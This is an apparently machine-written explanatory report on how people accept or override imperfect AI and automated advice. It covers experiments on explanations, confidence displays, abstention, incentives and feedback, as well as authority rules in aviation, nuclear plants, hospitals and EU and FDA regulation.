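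Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to *production* systems, the live systems that customers depend on. A rare miss there can do enormous damage, so review can be worthwhile even though people caught so little in the experiment. Suppose 1 in 50 production changes is dangerous and the classifier catches 89 percent of those. About 1 in 440 of the changes it allows will still be dangerous. If a careful reviewer catches half of these and spends five minutes on each change, the review is worthwhile when a dangerous change would do damage equivalent to more than about 74 hours of work. Losing a customer database could easily do that much damage. If the reviewer catches only 5 percent, as the testers did with the commands the classifier missed, the damage would have to exceed 700 hours of work.

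The recommendation therefore depends on reviewers being much more attentive than the testers were. That is plausible for someone who checks a few changes a day to a system they know, but neither the experiment nor the usage data measured how attentive such reviewers are. Willison prefers to rely less on reviewers by running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

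## Designs meant to help people tell good advice from bad

Designers have tried to improve how people use advice by changing what a system displays, when it gives advice, and how its users are trained and paid. Such changes can improve *discrimination*, which is how well people tell right advice from wrong. They can also make people accept more advice, both right and wrong, which raises accuracy if the system is usually better than they are and lowers it otherwise. Because either effect can raise accuracy, an experiment has to report separately how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice.

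### Splitting the advice into parts

A program that appraises used cars can assess the photographs and the technical data separately as well as together. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people decide better when they see those separate assessments. The 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had bought or evaluated a used car before, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. Each looked at 16 listings and judged whether the asking price was reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the AI's advice was correct for 75 percent of the listings.

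Participants would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had followed every recommendation, but they were right 63.9 percent of the time. They overrode right advice in 20.8 percent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent (75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9). They rejected about 39 percent of the wrong advice and 28 percent of the right advice, a ratio of 1.4. By the break-even rule, overriding a system that is right 75 percent of the time raises accuracy only if that ratio is above 3. Overriding at these rates would have raised accuracy only if the AI had been right less than about 58 percent of the time.

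One group saw just the AI's overall advice. The others also saw the separate verdicts, a written explanation, or both.

| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Overall advice and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice and an explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
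| All of these, with each verdict explained | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Correct decisions rose by about five points from the first row to the last, but participants hardly improved at telling right advice from wrong. With overall advice alone, they followed 68 percent of the right advice and 56 percent of the wrong advice, a gap of 12 points. With everything on the screen, they followed 77 and 65 percent, a gap of 13 points. They scored higher because they overrode the advice less often, and most of their overrides had been mistakes. Even the best group would have made more correct decisions by following all the advice.

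The separate verdicts changed behavior only when they agreed. In those cases, showing them led participants to follow right advice more often (80 percent of the time, up from 71) but to override wrong advice less often (25 percent, down from 38). Participants seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation. But Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

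Showing participants that the verdicts conflicted made no difference. They never learned the right answers, so they could not discover what a conflict meant. People might learn to use these conflicts in a system where they do predict errors.

### Explanations that people can check

In the car experiment, explanations gave a slightly clearer gain than separate verdicts, but they did not clearly help participants catch errors. Similarly, Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's decisions but adding explanations did not improve them further.

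Whether an explanation helps may depend on how hard the decision is. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which 200 people read short biographies and decided what the person in each one did for a living. Some participants also saw how parts of the text had contributed to the AI's answer. These explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice when the decision was easy. They helped less as decisions became harder, and in the hardest cases they tended to make people more likely to accept wrong advice.

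A reader who already suspects that a biography describes a nurse can see that the AI has put too much weight on the word "professor", but a reader with no idea of the answer can't tell whether the weight is right. The annotations that barely helped nurses monitoring patients may have had the same weakness. Zhang cites other work in which explanations did reduce acceptance of wrong advice by making the advice easier to verify, as the effort-cost model would predict.

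### Stating how often alarms are true

A plant or hospital could tell its staff how reliable an alarm system is. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) found that the choice of reliability figure matters. He reanalyzed an experiment in which 60 students kept a moving marker on target while an aid reported whether a set of images contained a threat. They could accept the report or leave the tracking task to look at the images.

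With the less reliable aid, 54 percent of alarms and 92 percent of all-clears were right. One group of students was told these predictive values. Another was told that the aid caught 87 percent of threats and gave the all-clear in 69 percent of harmless cases. Both descriptions were accurate, but the second made the alarms look more trustworthy than the all-clears, when the opposite was true.

| Accepted without looking at the images | Alarms | All-clears |
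|---|---|---|
| Students told the predictive values | About 18% | About 84% |
| Students told the hit rate and the all-clear rate | About 33% | About 38% |

Students who knew the predictive values checked most alarms and trusted most all-clears, which is sensible with this aid. The others checked more than half of the all-clears, even though 92 percent were right. The figures they had were useful only when combined with the base rate.

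In a second experiment, Schuler compared students who knew the predictive values with students who had no reliability figures. Those with the figures adjusted slightly faster, but the others performed about as well because they learned from the result of each trial. Such figures are probably more useful at work, where operators often don't find out whether an alarm was true.

### Graded alarms and confidence displays

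A predictive value describes all of a system's alarms together, so an operator can't use it to choose between two of them. A *graded alarm* has several levels, such as "possible" and "probable". Suppose a system gives 50 alarms, of which 27 are true. It labels 20 alarms probable, of which 18 are true, and 30 possible, of which 9 are true. An operator with time to check 30 alarms can act on every probable alarm without checking it and check the rest, which deals with all 27 hazards and leads to 2 needless responses. Without the labels, the operator would have to act on 20 unchecked alarms chosen at random, and about 9 of those responses would be needless.

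Experiments have not consistently shown this benefit. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which tested student pilots on a traffic display, found no advantage for a three-level alert over a two-level one. Schuler's review of research on displaying likelihoods found that people performed better in some experiments but used the information poorly in others.

AI systems can also display a confidence figure for each answer. The figures are *calibrated* if they match how often the answers are right, so that answers with 90 percent confidence, for example, are right nine times in ten. Unlike average accuracy, a calibrated figure gives the likelihood that the advice is right in the case at hand, which the break-even rule requires.

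The best test with professionals is a flight-simulator experiment that McGuirl and Sarter published in 2006. Thirty instructor pilots flew approaches with a decision aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change from moment to moment. Pilots with the changing display had fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which suggests that they got better at telling good advice from bad and didn't just trust the aid more or less.

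Zhang reports that showing people how uncertain an AI system is has repeatedly helped them decide when to accept its advice. The main practical problem is that AI systems are often wrong with high confidence. If a system displays 95 percent confidence in its worst mistakes, people have a reason to accept them, so a hospital would have to test the confidence figures as well as the predictions on its own patients.

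### AI that sometimes withholds advice

A system could also give no advice when it is unsure. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, including only 5 of the 10 where it is least sure. If it gives no advice in those 10, its remaining advice is right in 85 of 90 cases, or about 94 percent. The break-even ratio rises from 9 to 17, so people should override the remaining advice less often. They also have to decide the other 10 cases alone, which is an improvement only if they are right in more than half of them.

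In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. For each decision, they answered, saw any advice the AI gave, and could then change their answer. One group always received advice. For the other group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions, and the instructions explained that it advised only when its input was likely to help. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, which the researchers used to compare the groups.

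Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance was 38 percent with constant advice and 53 percent with the AI that sometimes withheld it. Among the rest, it was 73 and 68 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. How skilled people thought they were predicted their reactions, but their accuracy before seeing the advice did not.

Constant advice seems to have tired the self-rated experts. When their first answer was wrong, those who always got advice accepted 57 percent of it early on and 41 percent later. Among those whose AI sometimes withheld advice, acceptance rose from 61 to 67 percent. This second group also reported less mental effort, which fits the overload explanation of alert fatigue.

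The AI's advice was never wrong, so the experiment can't show whether withholding advice helps people catch errors. The AI also withheld advice at random, not when it was unsure. The self-rated experts ended up with more correct answers, but accepting more advice was bound to help when all of it was correct. If some of the advice had been wrong, they might have accepted more wrong advice too.

### "Look here" and "do this"

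Some warnings indicate only that a decision is important, which avoids the risk of recommending the wrong action. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues call these *attention signals*. An *action signal* also includes a recommended action. In collision avoidance, a traffic advisory is an attention signal and a resolution advisory is an action signal.

The researchers had about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles, play full games under three conditions. In some games, a chess program showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it alerted them that the position was critical but did not suggest a move. In the rest, they had no help.

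Players did better with either signal than with none. Action signals, which showed the best move, improved the immediate decision more than attention signals, which only told players to look for a good move. But once the action signals stopped, players took longer and made more mistakes. Players' later moves improved after attention signals. Expert players gained over 70 percent as much from attention signals as from action signals. Weaker players gained less, presumably because they couldn't find a good move even when they knew to look for one.

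Poulidis and colleagues attribute the later mistakes to reduced effort, because players who received the answer thought less about the position. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) point to another possible cause. A strong program chooses the move that is best if equally strong moves follow, so its advice can lead a human player into a position they don't know how to handle. They propose taking the player's likely next moves into account. The same reasoning could apply to a treatment that works only if a small hospital can manage its complications.

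The chess program was extremely accurate, so the experiment did not test how players respond to bad advice. An attention signal has an advantage when the program is wrong, because a false signal wastes time but doesn't suggest a wrong answer. It is much less useful when the person has no time to think, as when a pilot is 25 seconds from a collision and needs an instruction.

The CONCERN score, which reduced deaths in its hospital trial, was close to an attention signal because it did not tell staff what to do. Nobody compared it with a version that recommended treatments, so the trial supports using the score but does not show whether attention signals work better than recommendations.

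### Answering before seeing the advice

Some designs require people to enter their own answer before seeing the AI's. Others make them wait for the advice. Researchers call both *cognitive forcing* because they are meant to make people think about the case before accepting an answer. According to Zhang, such designs can reduce how often people accept wrong advice, but users dislike them.

People who accept less wrong advice aren't necessarily better at telling good advice from bad, because those who have committed to an answer may also reject more correct advice. The dermatologists described earlier answered first and rejected almost all advice that contradicted them. The clinicians in the ear study also answered first, but they accepted most of the advice that contradicted them. Neither study randomly assigned whether people answered before or after seeing the advice, so we can't tell how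 much answering first contributed to either result.

Having doctors answer before they see the AI's advice also creates a useful record. A hospital that stores their first and final answers can later count how often each doctor's changes were improvements.

The extra work may make the procedure impractical in some jobs. Pilots Zhang interviewed said they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also rejected having to question each recommendation because they thought it would be more of a burden than a help. Zhang suggests that the AI should support the earlier steps of a decision, such as comparing possible airports for a diversion, and offer a recommendation only near the end.

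### Pay and feedback

Holstein and colleagues tested their proposed bonus for independent work on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants chose between accepting the AI's answer and working it out themselves. One group earned 6 pence per right answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had worked the answer out themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had worked the answer out themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

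| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer where AI was better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accepted the AI's answer where people were better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses reduced acceptance most where the AI was better, which is where accepting its advice would have helped most. Some of this reduction was only apparent, because participants offered a bonus on every image often chose to work alone and then entered the AI's answer anyway to collect the money. The rate was 45 percent, compared with 17 percent without a bonus.

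The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. Holstein and colleagues report this as statistically significant, but with 60 people per group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Participants offered this bonus also worked more slowly, getting about 15 images right in the five minutes, compared with about 16 for those without a bonus.

Pay combined with immediate feedback worked much better. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI chatbot, secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny *cognitive surrender*. In one experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The rest got neither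 the bonus nor the feedback.

| When participants consulted the chatbot | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed its right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Overrode its wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Participants with the bonus and feedback followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, which raised the ratio in the break-even rule from about 1.6 to 5.4. In a task with two options, this means overriding would help if the AI were right less than 84 percent of the time, up from 62 percent at the lower ratio.

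Part of the improvement probably came from participants thinking harder about the puzzles themselves. On a question they answered without the chatbot, the bonus and feedback raised the share of right answers from 42 to 64 percent. Someone who has solved a puzzle can easily see when the chatbot's answer is wrong. Even so, participants with the bonus and feedback followed more than half of its wrong answers.

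Shaw and Nave did not test pay and feedback separately, so either could be responsible. Feedback alone did not prevent poor overrides in the student experiments with alarms and cues. Pay also has limits, since *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know an answer, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. Few workplaces could copy Shaw and Nave's feedback. A doctor, for example, may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. A hospital could come closer by having doctors practice on old cases with known outcomes.

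### More time and shorter sessions

In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, having more time didn't make people better at rejecting a chatbot's wrong answers. Some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had no limit. Without the chatbot, those with unlimited time were right 47 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for those with the limit. But when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about equally often, 75 percent of the time without the limit and 72 percent with it. They seem to have used the extra time to solve puzzles rather than to check the chatbot's answers.

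Breaks did not help much either. Zhang describes an experiment in which 47 people made 50 decisions with AI advice, either in one sitting or in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. In both groups, people accepted more wrong advice and decided faster as they went along. Familiarity with the system may have made them less careful even when they weren't tired.

### Practice with a system that fails

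Operators usually learn to use an aid while it is working properly, so they may not see it make a serious error until they are on the job. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado, for example, had received little training in recognizing false alarms.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had twenty-four people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, they exposed some of the participants to rare errors by the aid. These participants later checked more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses than the others did. The researchers concluded that such training reduces careless acceptance but may not be enough to prevent people from following a wrong diagnosis.

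More checking should help people tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, since a person who looks at the right readings can confirm or reject what the system says. However, 24 people are too few to measure how much the training reduced actual mistakes. The training's effect might also fade after months of correct diagnoses, in which case operators would need regular practice, as pilots do in simulators.

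### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the designs by how strong the evidence is that they help people tell good advice from bad. Some low-ranked designs still improve decisions in other ways.

| Rank and design | Evidence on discrimination | Tested on professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confidence for each case | Helped in several experiments, but depends on accurate confidence figures | Yes, instructor pilots in a simulator |
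| 2. Pay with immediate feedback | Clear improvement in one large experiment with puzzles | No |
| 3. Stated predictive values | Helped students treat alarms and all-clears differently | No |
| 4. Training with failures | More checking in one small experiment | No |
| 5. Answering first | Less acceptance of wrong advice, with a possible loss of right advice | Doctors have answered first in several studies, but not in a random order |
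| 6. Graded alarms | Good in theory, with mixed results | Student pilots |
| 7. Attention signals | Better chess, but no test with wrong signals | Chess masters, and hospital staff without a comparison to action signals |
| 8. Withholding advice | Changed acceptance, but all the advice was right | No |
| 9. Explanations and separate verdicts | Mostly more acceptance of right and wrong advice alike | Mostly nursing students |

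Pay with feedback and confidence displays rank close together in the first two places. Pay with feedback has the clearest measurements, but they come from one experiment whose conditions would be hard to reproduce at work. Several experiments support confidence displays, including one in which professionals handled a realistic hazard.

Results from students and online participants may not apply to professionals, who can misuse advice for different reasons. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists gave too little weight to an AI that outperformed about three-quarters of them. The researchers traced this almost entirely to neglect of the AI's predictions. In a related experiment on fact-checking, people also gave the AI too little weight, but mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Feedback on their own mistakes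 might help the fact-checkers, whereas the radiologists would need to learn how often the AI is right when it disagrees with them. For people like these radiologists, even a design that only made them accept the AI's advice more often could improve the average diagnosis, although they would also follow more of its errors.

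## Who has the final say, and who is blamed

People will sometimes disagree with a system's advice, even when it is presented well, so someone must have the final say. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine assign that authority differently, depending on how quickly the danger develops and who has better information. If the decision to follow or override the advice turns out badly, a court may later rule on whether the person who made it was at fault, and people who expect this may choose differently.

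### A collision advisory outranks the controller

ICAO's *Operation of ACAS Equipment*, from the International Civil Aviation Organization, tells pilots who receive a resolution advisory (RA) to:

- "respond immediately by following the RA as indicated", unless this would "jeopardize the safety of the aeroplane"
- "follow the RA even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction
- "not manoeuvre in the opposite sense to an RA"

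Warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or approaching ground take precedence over the advisory. The ban on maneuvering opposite to the advisory states no exception, so a pilot who can't safely follow an advisory to climb still shouldn't descend. A safety notice that FlightGlobal reported gives the example of an aircraft already near its maximum altitude, whose pilot should "climb at least a little".

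The same ICAO text says that nothing in these procedures prevents pilots from using their "best judgement and full authority" to avert a collision. Read alone, this would let a pilot override any advisory, and similar wording was part of the confusion before the Überlingen collision. Read with the three instructions, it leaves the captain responsible for the aircraft but with far fewer acceptable reasons for an override.

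ICAO explained its reasons in *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter it sent to governments two months after Überlingen. Controllers may not know that an advisory has sounded, so they can give the opposite instruction. The two aircraft's advisories are also coordinated, so a pilot who doesn't respond makes the other aircraft's system less effective than if the pilot's own aircraft had no such system. FlightGlobal adds that the controller's radar updates more slowly than the onboard system, which matters most when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

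Pilots lose discretion under this rule, but their international federation supports it. IFALPA's *Follow the TCAS RA* calls for training pilots to follow every advisory, even when they believe they have the other aircraft in sight.

The rule had appeared before 2002, in training objectives that ICAO circulated in 1997. They told pilots to follow the advisory if a controller contradicted it. This guidance evidently did not reach every pilot, and ICAO's letter asked governments to put the procedure into airlines' manuals and to test pilots on it regularly.

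Controllers give up authority too. Under the CAA version of the rule, a controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". Once the aircraft leaves its cleared path to follow the advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft that the maneuver affects. That responsibility returns when the controller acknowledges that the crew has resumed its clearance, or is resuming it and has accepted a new one. The rule therefore shifts authority and responsibility together, at points everyone knows in advance.

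### Nuclear operators can start a shutdown but not freely block one

A nuclear plant's protection system can *trip* the reactor, or shut it down automatically, without an operator's approval when a measurement passes a safety limit. A safety guide from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, advises designing new plants so that operators don't need to act during the first 30 minutes of the accidents the designers planned for.

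The guide also restricts how operators can interfere with the protection system. The system should prevent actions that would make it less effective, but should not counteract operators' correct actions during an accident. Once a safety action starts, it runs to completion even if the reading that triggered it returns to normal. The equipment then stays in its safe state until an operator deliberately resets it. If the ordinary control system and the protection system send a device different commands, the protection system's command takes priority.

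Operators can still start a shutdown themselves. Guidance from the AEC (1973), then the US nuclear regulator, calls for control-room switches that let operators start each protective action by hand. These switches should share as little equipment as possible with the automatic system, so that no single failure disables both.

A simple calculation shows why operators have more power to start a trip than to block one. Suppose the automatic system fails to act in 1 of 1,000 real emergencies, an operator fails in 1 of 10 (the rate that companies typically claim for operator action), and the two failures are independent. If the operator can only start a trip, the reactor keeps running only when both fail, or in 1 of 10,000 emergencies. If the operator can also block a trip, and wrongly blocks 1 in 10 of those that are needed, the reactor keeps running in about 1 of 10 emergencies, which makes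 the automatic system no more reliable than the operator.

Plants do need some exceptions. During startup, for example, operators have to bypass a trip that limits power, or the reactor could never get past that limit. The IAEA guide recommends that the control room show when such a bypass is active. If the conditions that justified it no longer hold, the system should cancel the bypass, put the plant in a state where the bypass is permissible, or start protective action. This makes it less likely that a forgotten bypass will leave the plant unprotected.

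The drawback of this arrangement is needless trips. The IAEA warns that they stress equipment, interrupt production and erode operators' confidence, which could lead operators to disregard valid signals later. Plants can accept some needless trips because a shut-down reactor is usually safer than a running one. Other fields don't always have such a safe default. A patient may need the drug that the software recommends stopping, and an aircraft can't shut down in midair.

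### Three levels of alert in a Shanghai hospital

Hospitals can vary a doctor's authority with the seriousness of the alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a year of outpatient and emergency prescriptions at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The hospital's software checked about 2.6 million prescriptions against fixed rules and flagged 123,914 (4.8 percent) as "irrational".

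| Level of alert | What the doctor could do | Prescriptions flagged | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Issue the prescription unchanged | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise it or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise it, or be unable to issue it | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The mandatory figure mostly reflects what the software allowed, so it doesn't show that doctors found those alerts more convincing. The study also doesn't show that stopping the prescriptions was right, because it counted a prescription as irrational if it broke one of the software's rules, without independently checking each case or recording what happened to the patients. A near-total block can do harm, as it did in the Philadelphia trial, where four patients got a drug late or not at all.

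The type of problem also mattered. Doctors gave up 68 percent of prescriptions that the software flagged for dose or frequency but only 1.7 percent of those flagged because the drug didn't suit the diagnosis. A doctor can fix a dose in seconds, whereas accepting that a drug doesn't suit the diagnosis may mean giving up the treatment. The dose of a nasal spray accounted for 37 percent of all the prescriptions stopped. Pharmacists had revised the dosing rule for children in April 2024, and the number of flagged doses rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. The hospital did not assign alerts to levels at random, so the type of problem probably explains some of the difference between levels.

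After a warning, a pharmacist was supposed to review the doctor's reason for going ahead if one was online, but the software issued the prescription if the pharmacist didn't answer within 30 seconds. Only 1,384 prescriptions reached a pharmacist, and time ran out on 295 of them, or about one in five. Pharmacists disapproved 220, but doctors could overrule them by giving a reason. Doctors rejected the pharmacist's decision in 60 cases and issued the prescription in 58 of them.

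### Calling a second person only after a disagreement

The *hybrid confirmation tree* gives the second person more power and uses them only where the first person and an AI disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, describe it for decisions with two options:

1. A person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who also decides independently, breaks the tie.

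Suppose two people and an AI are each right 80 percent of the time and make independent errors. The first person and the AI are both right in 64 of 100 cases and disagree in 32. The second person decides those 32 and gets about 26 right, so together the three are right in about 90 cases, compared with 80 for any of them alone.

The gain is smaller in real cases, because people and AI often make the same mistakes. Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. They simulated the tree by pairing people who had judged the same case without help, then compared its accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice in the usual way. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall (95 percent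 interval 3.73 to 5.27).

The two arrangements differ in how they resolve disagreements:

| Share of disagreements resolved correctly | AI right (21% of all cases) | AI wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 34% | 80% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 71% | 47% |

People who got ordinary advice usually kept their first answer, which helped when the AI was wrong but hurt when it was right. The second person in the tree had no first answer to defend. In 100 cases with 34 disagreements, people resolve about 17 or 18 of the disagreements correctly with ordinary advice and about 21 with the tree.

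The tree is therefore worse at catching the AI's errors. It gains 37 points in disagreements where the AI is right and loses 33 in those where the AI is wrong. At these rates, the tree helps only if the AI is right in more than about 47 percent of disagreements. In these datasets, the AI was right in about 62 percent. An organization that mainly fears rare, serious errors by the AI might prefer ordinary advice even though it is less accurate on average.

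The tree also cannot catch an error that the AI and the first person share, because it accepts their answer without further review when they agree. The AI was wrong in 23 percent of cases. The first person disagreed with the AI's wrong answer in only 13 percent of all cases, and gave the same wrong answer in the other 10 percent.

The tree's main drawback is that it takes a second person's time. That person had to break a tie in about a third of cases on average, ranging from 22 percent for book reviews to 49 percent for fake hotel reviews. At the average rate, each additional correct decision takes seven or eight extra human judgments. Only the tree had a second person in the comparison with ordinary advice, so some of the gain may come from the extra person and not from keeping the judgments independent.

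The second person's skill also matters. In the five datasets where the same people had worked with and without AI, a strong second person raised accuracy by 6 to 17 points over ordinary advice, depending on how good the first person was, while a weak one lowered it by 1 to 3 points. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors read every scan and call a senior doctor only for disagreements.

The tree also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all on the task of spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right only 51 percent of the time on that task, so they made poor tiebreakers.

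Nobody in this analysis worked under the decision tree. In a real hospital, a doctor called to break a tie would know that the case was disputed and might guess which answer came from the AI. First readers might also take less care if they knew that an AI, and perhaps a colleague, would catch their mistakes.

### What European and American rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard or override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and migration authorities from this double check if it would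 be disproportionate.

None of this is binding yet. Under *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026 by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in many medical devices.

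American regulation of medical software depends partly on whether a clinician can check the software's advice. Under a 2016 law, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exemption. To qualify, software must meet four conditions, including that it let health professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

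Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list what the agency recommends giving clinicians for this review:

- the software's purpose and intended users
- the patient information it needs
- a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of clinical tests
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including what is unknown

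Software for urgent decisions fails the test even if it provides all of this. Faruq and Deoras explain that automation bias increases when people don't have time to consider other information. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble may be exempt from regulation, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis or stroke also counts as a device. Companies can still sell such software, but the FDA oversees it.

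The FDA has not defined how urgent a decision must be to count as "time-critical", as the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out. The test also concerns what the software is meant to let clinicians do, so a program can pass by giving them good information even if few have time to read it.

### Whether people can use a right to override

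A legal right to reject advice doesn't help much if the person holding it can't tell when the advice is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had full authority to hold fire, but they had only about a minute to decide and no good way to identify the aircraft. The Shanghai pharmacists had authority to object, but only 30 seconds to do so.

Under the IAEA guide's more demanding standard, a nuclear plant may rely on manual action alone only if it can show that operators have clear and sufficient information, written procedures, training, adequate controls and enough time to assess the situation and act. The AI Act requires organizations to give human oversight to people with the necessary competence, authority and support. Support could include time, but a hospital might meet this duty on paper by naming a nurse as overseer without changing the nurse's workload. If the nurse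 receives 40 alerts in a shift and each takes five minutes to check properly, checking them all would take more than three hours.

An audit at a Romanian hospital shows how hard it is to establish whether oversight took place. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use* (Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues, 2026) audited 87 nurses who responded to alerts about deteriorating patients, checking ten alerts per nurse. The hospital had written its own oversight procedure in anticipation of the AI Act. Among other steps, nurses had to record that they had verified the AI's output before acting on it, note the software version and report implausible results. Of the 87 nurses, 44 met every requirement in all ten alerts.

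The test was strict, since a nurse who completed every step for 93 percent of alerts would have only about an even chance of passing. Seventy percent of nurses trained in AI rules passed, compared with 36 percent of the others, but the difference was no longer clear once the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups. The audit also measured documentation, so it could count checks that nurses recorded but did not make.

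### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with AI

A doctor who has the final say may also be the one a patient sues. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects this liability, using 1,334 mock jurors. Jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and another who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied what each juror learned about the AI.

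| What jurors learned in the brain bleed case | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are wrong | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Jurors sided against the radiologist more often when the AI had caught the bleed than when it had also missed it, by 23 percentage points. An AI that agreed gave the radiologist little protection. The share of jurors siding against the radiologist fell from 56 percent without AI to 50 percent, a drop that could be due to chance, since each version had only about 270 jurors. In the chest case, which *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes as a missed lung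 cancer, 78.7 percent sided against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI.

Information about the AI's errors had a large effect on jurors. The *false discovery rate* is the share of a system's warnings that are false, so a rate of 50 percent means a positive predictive value of 50 percent. Without that figure, jurors may have assumed that the AI was nearly always right, which would make ignoring it look reckless. When jurors know that half its flags are false, they can more easily understand why a radiologist trusted their own reading. But the figure may also lead jurors to excuse too much. Under the threshold rule, a flag with an even chance of being true deserves a careful response when a miss could cause brain damage.

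How a radiologist works with the AI can also affect who is blamed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. According to the abstract, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7 percent) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) when the radiologist read it twice.

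The two versions differed in the number of readings and in whether the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's output, so either difference could explain the result. The experiment also doesn't show that reading twice finds more bleeds, because the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. A hospital might therefore adopt double reading because it looks careful, and spend radiologists' time on it without improving diagnoses.

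Mock jurors are an imperfect substitute for real ones. They read a short description and heard no lawyers or expert witnesses. Their answers are also weak evidence about the many cases that end in a settlement. Researchers have few real verdicts to study instead. Bettelheim reports that courts have set few precedents on AI and malpractice in fields such as radiology.

### How blame favors deference

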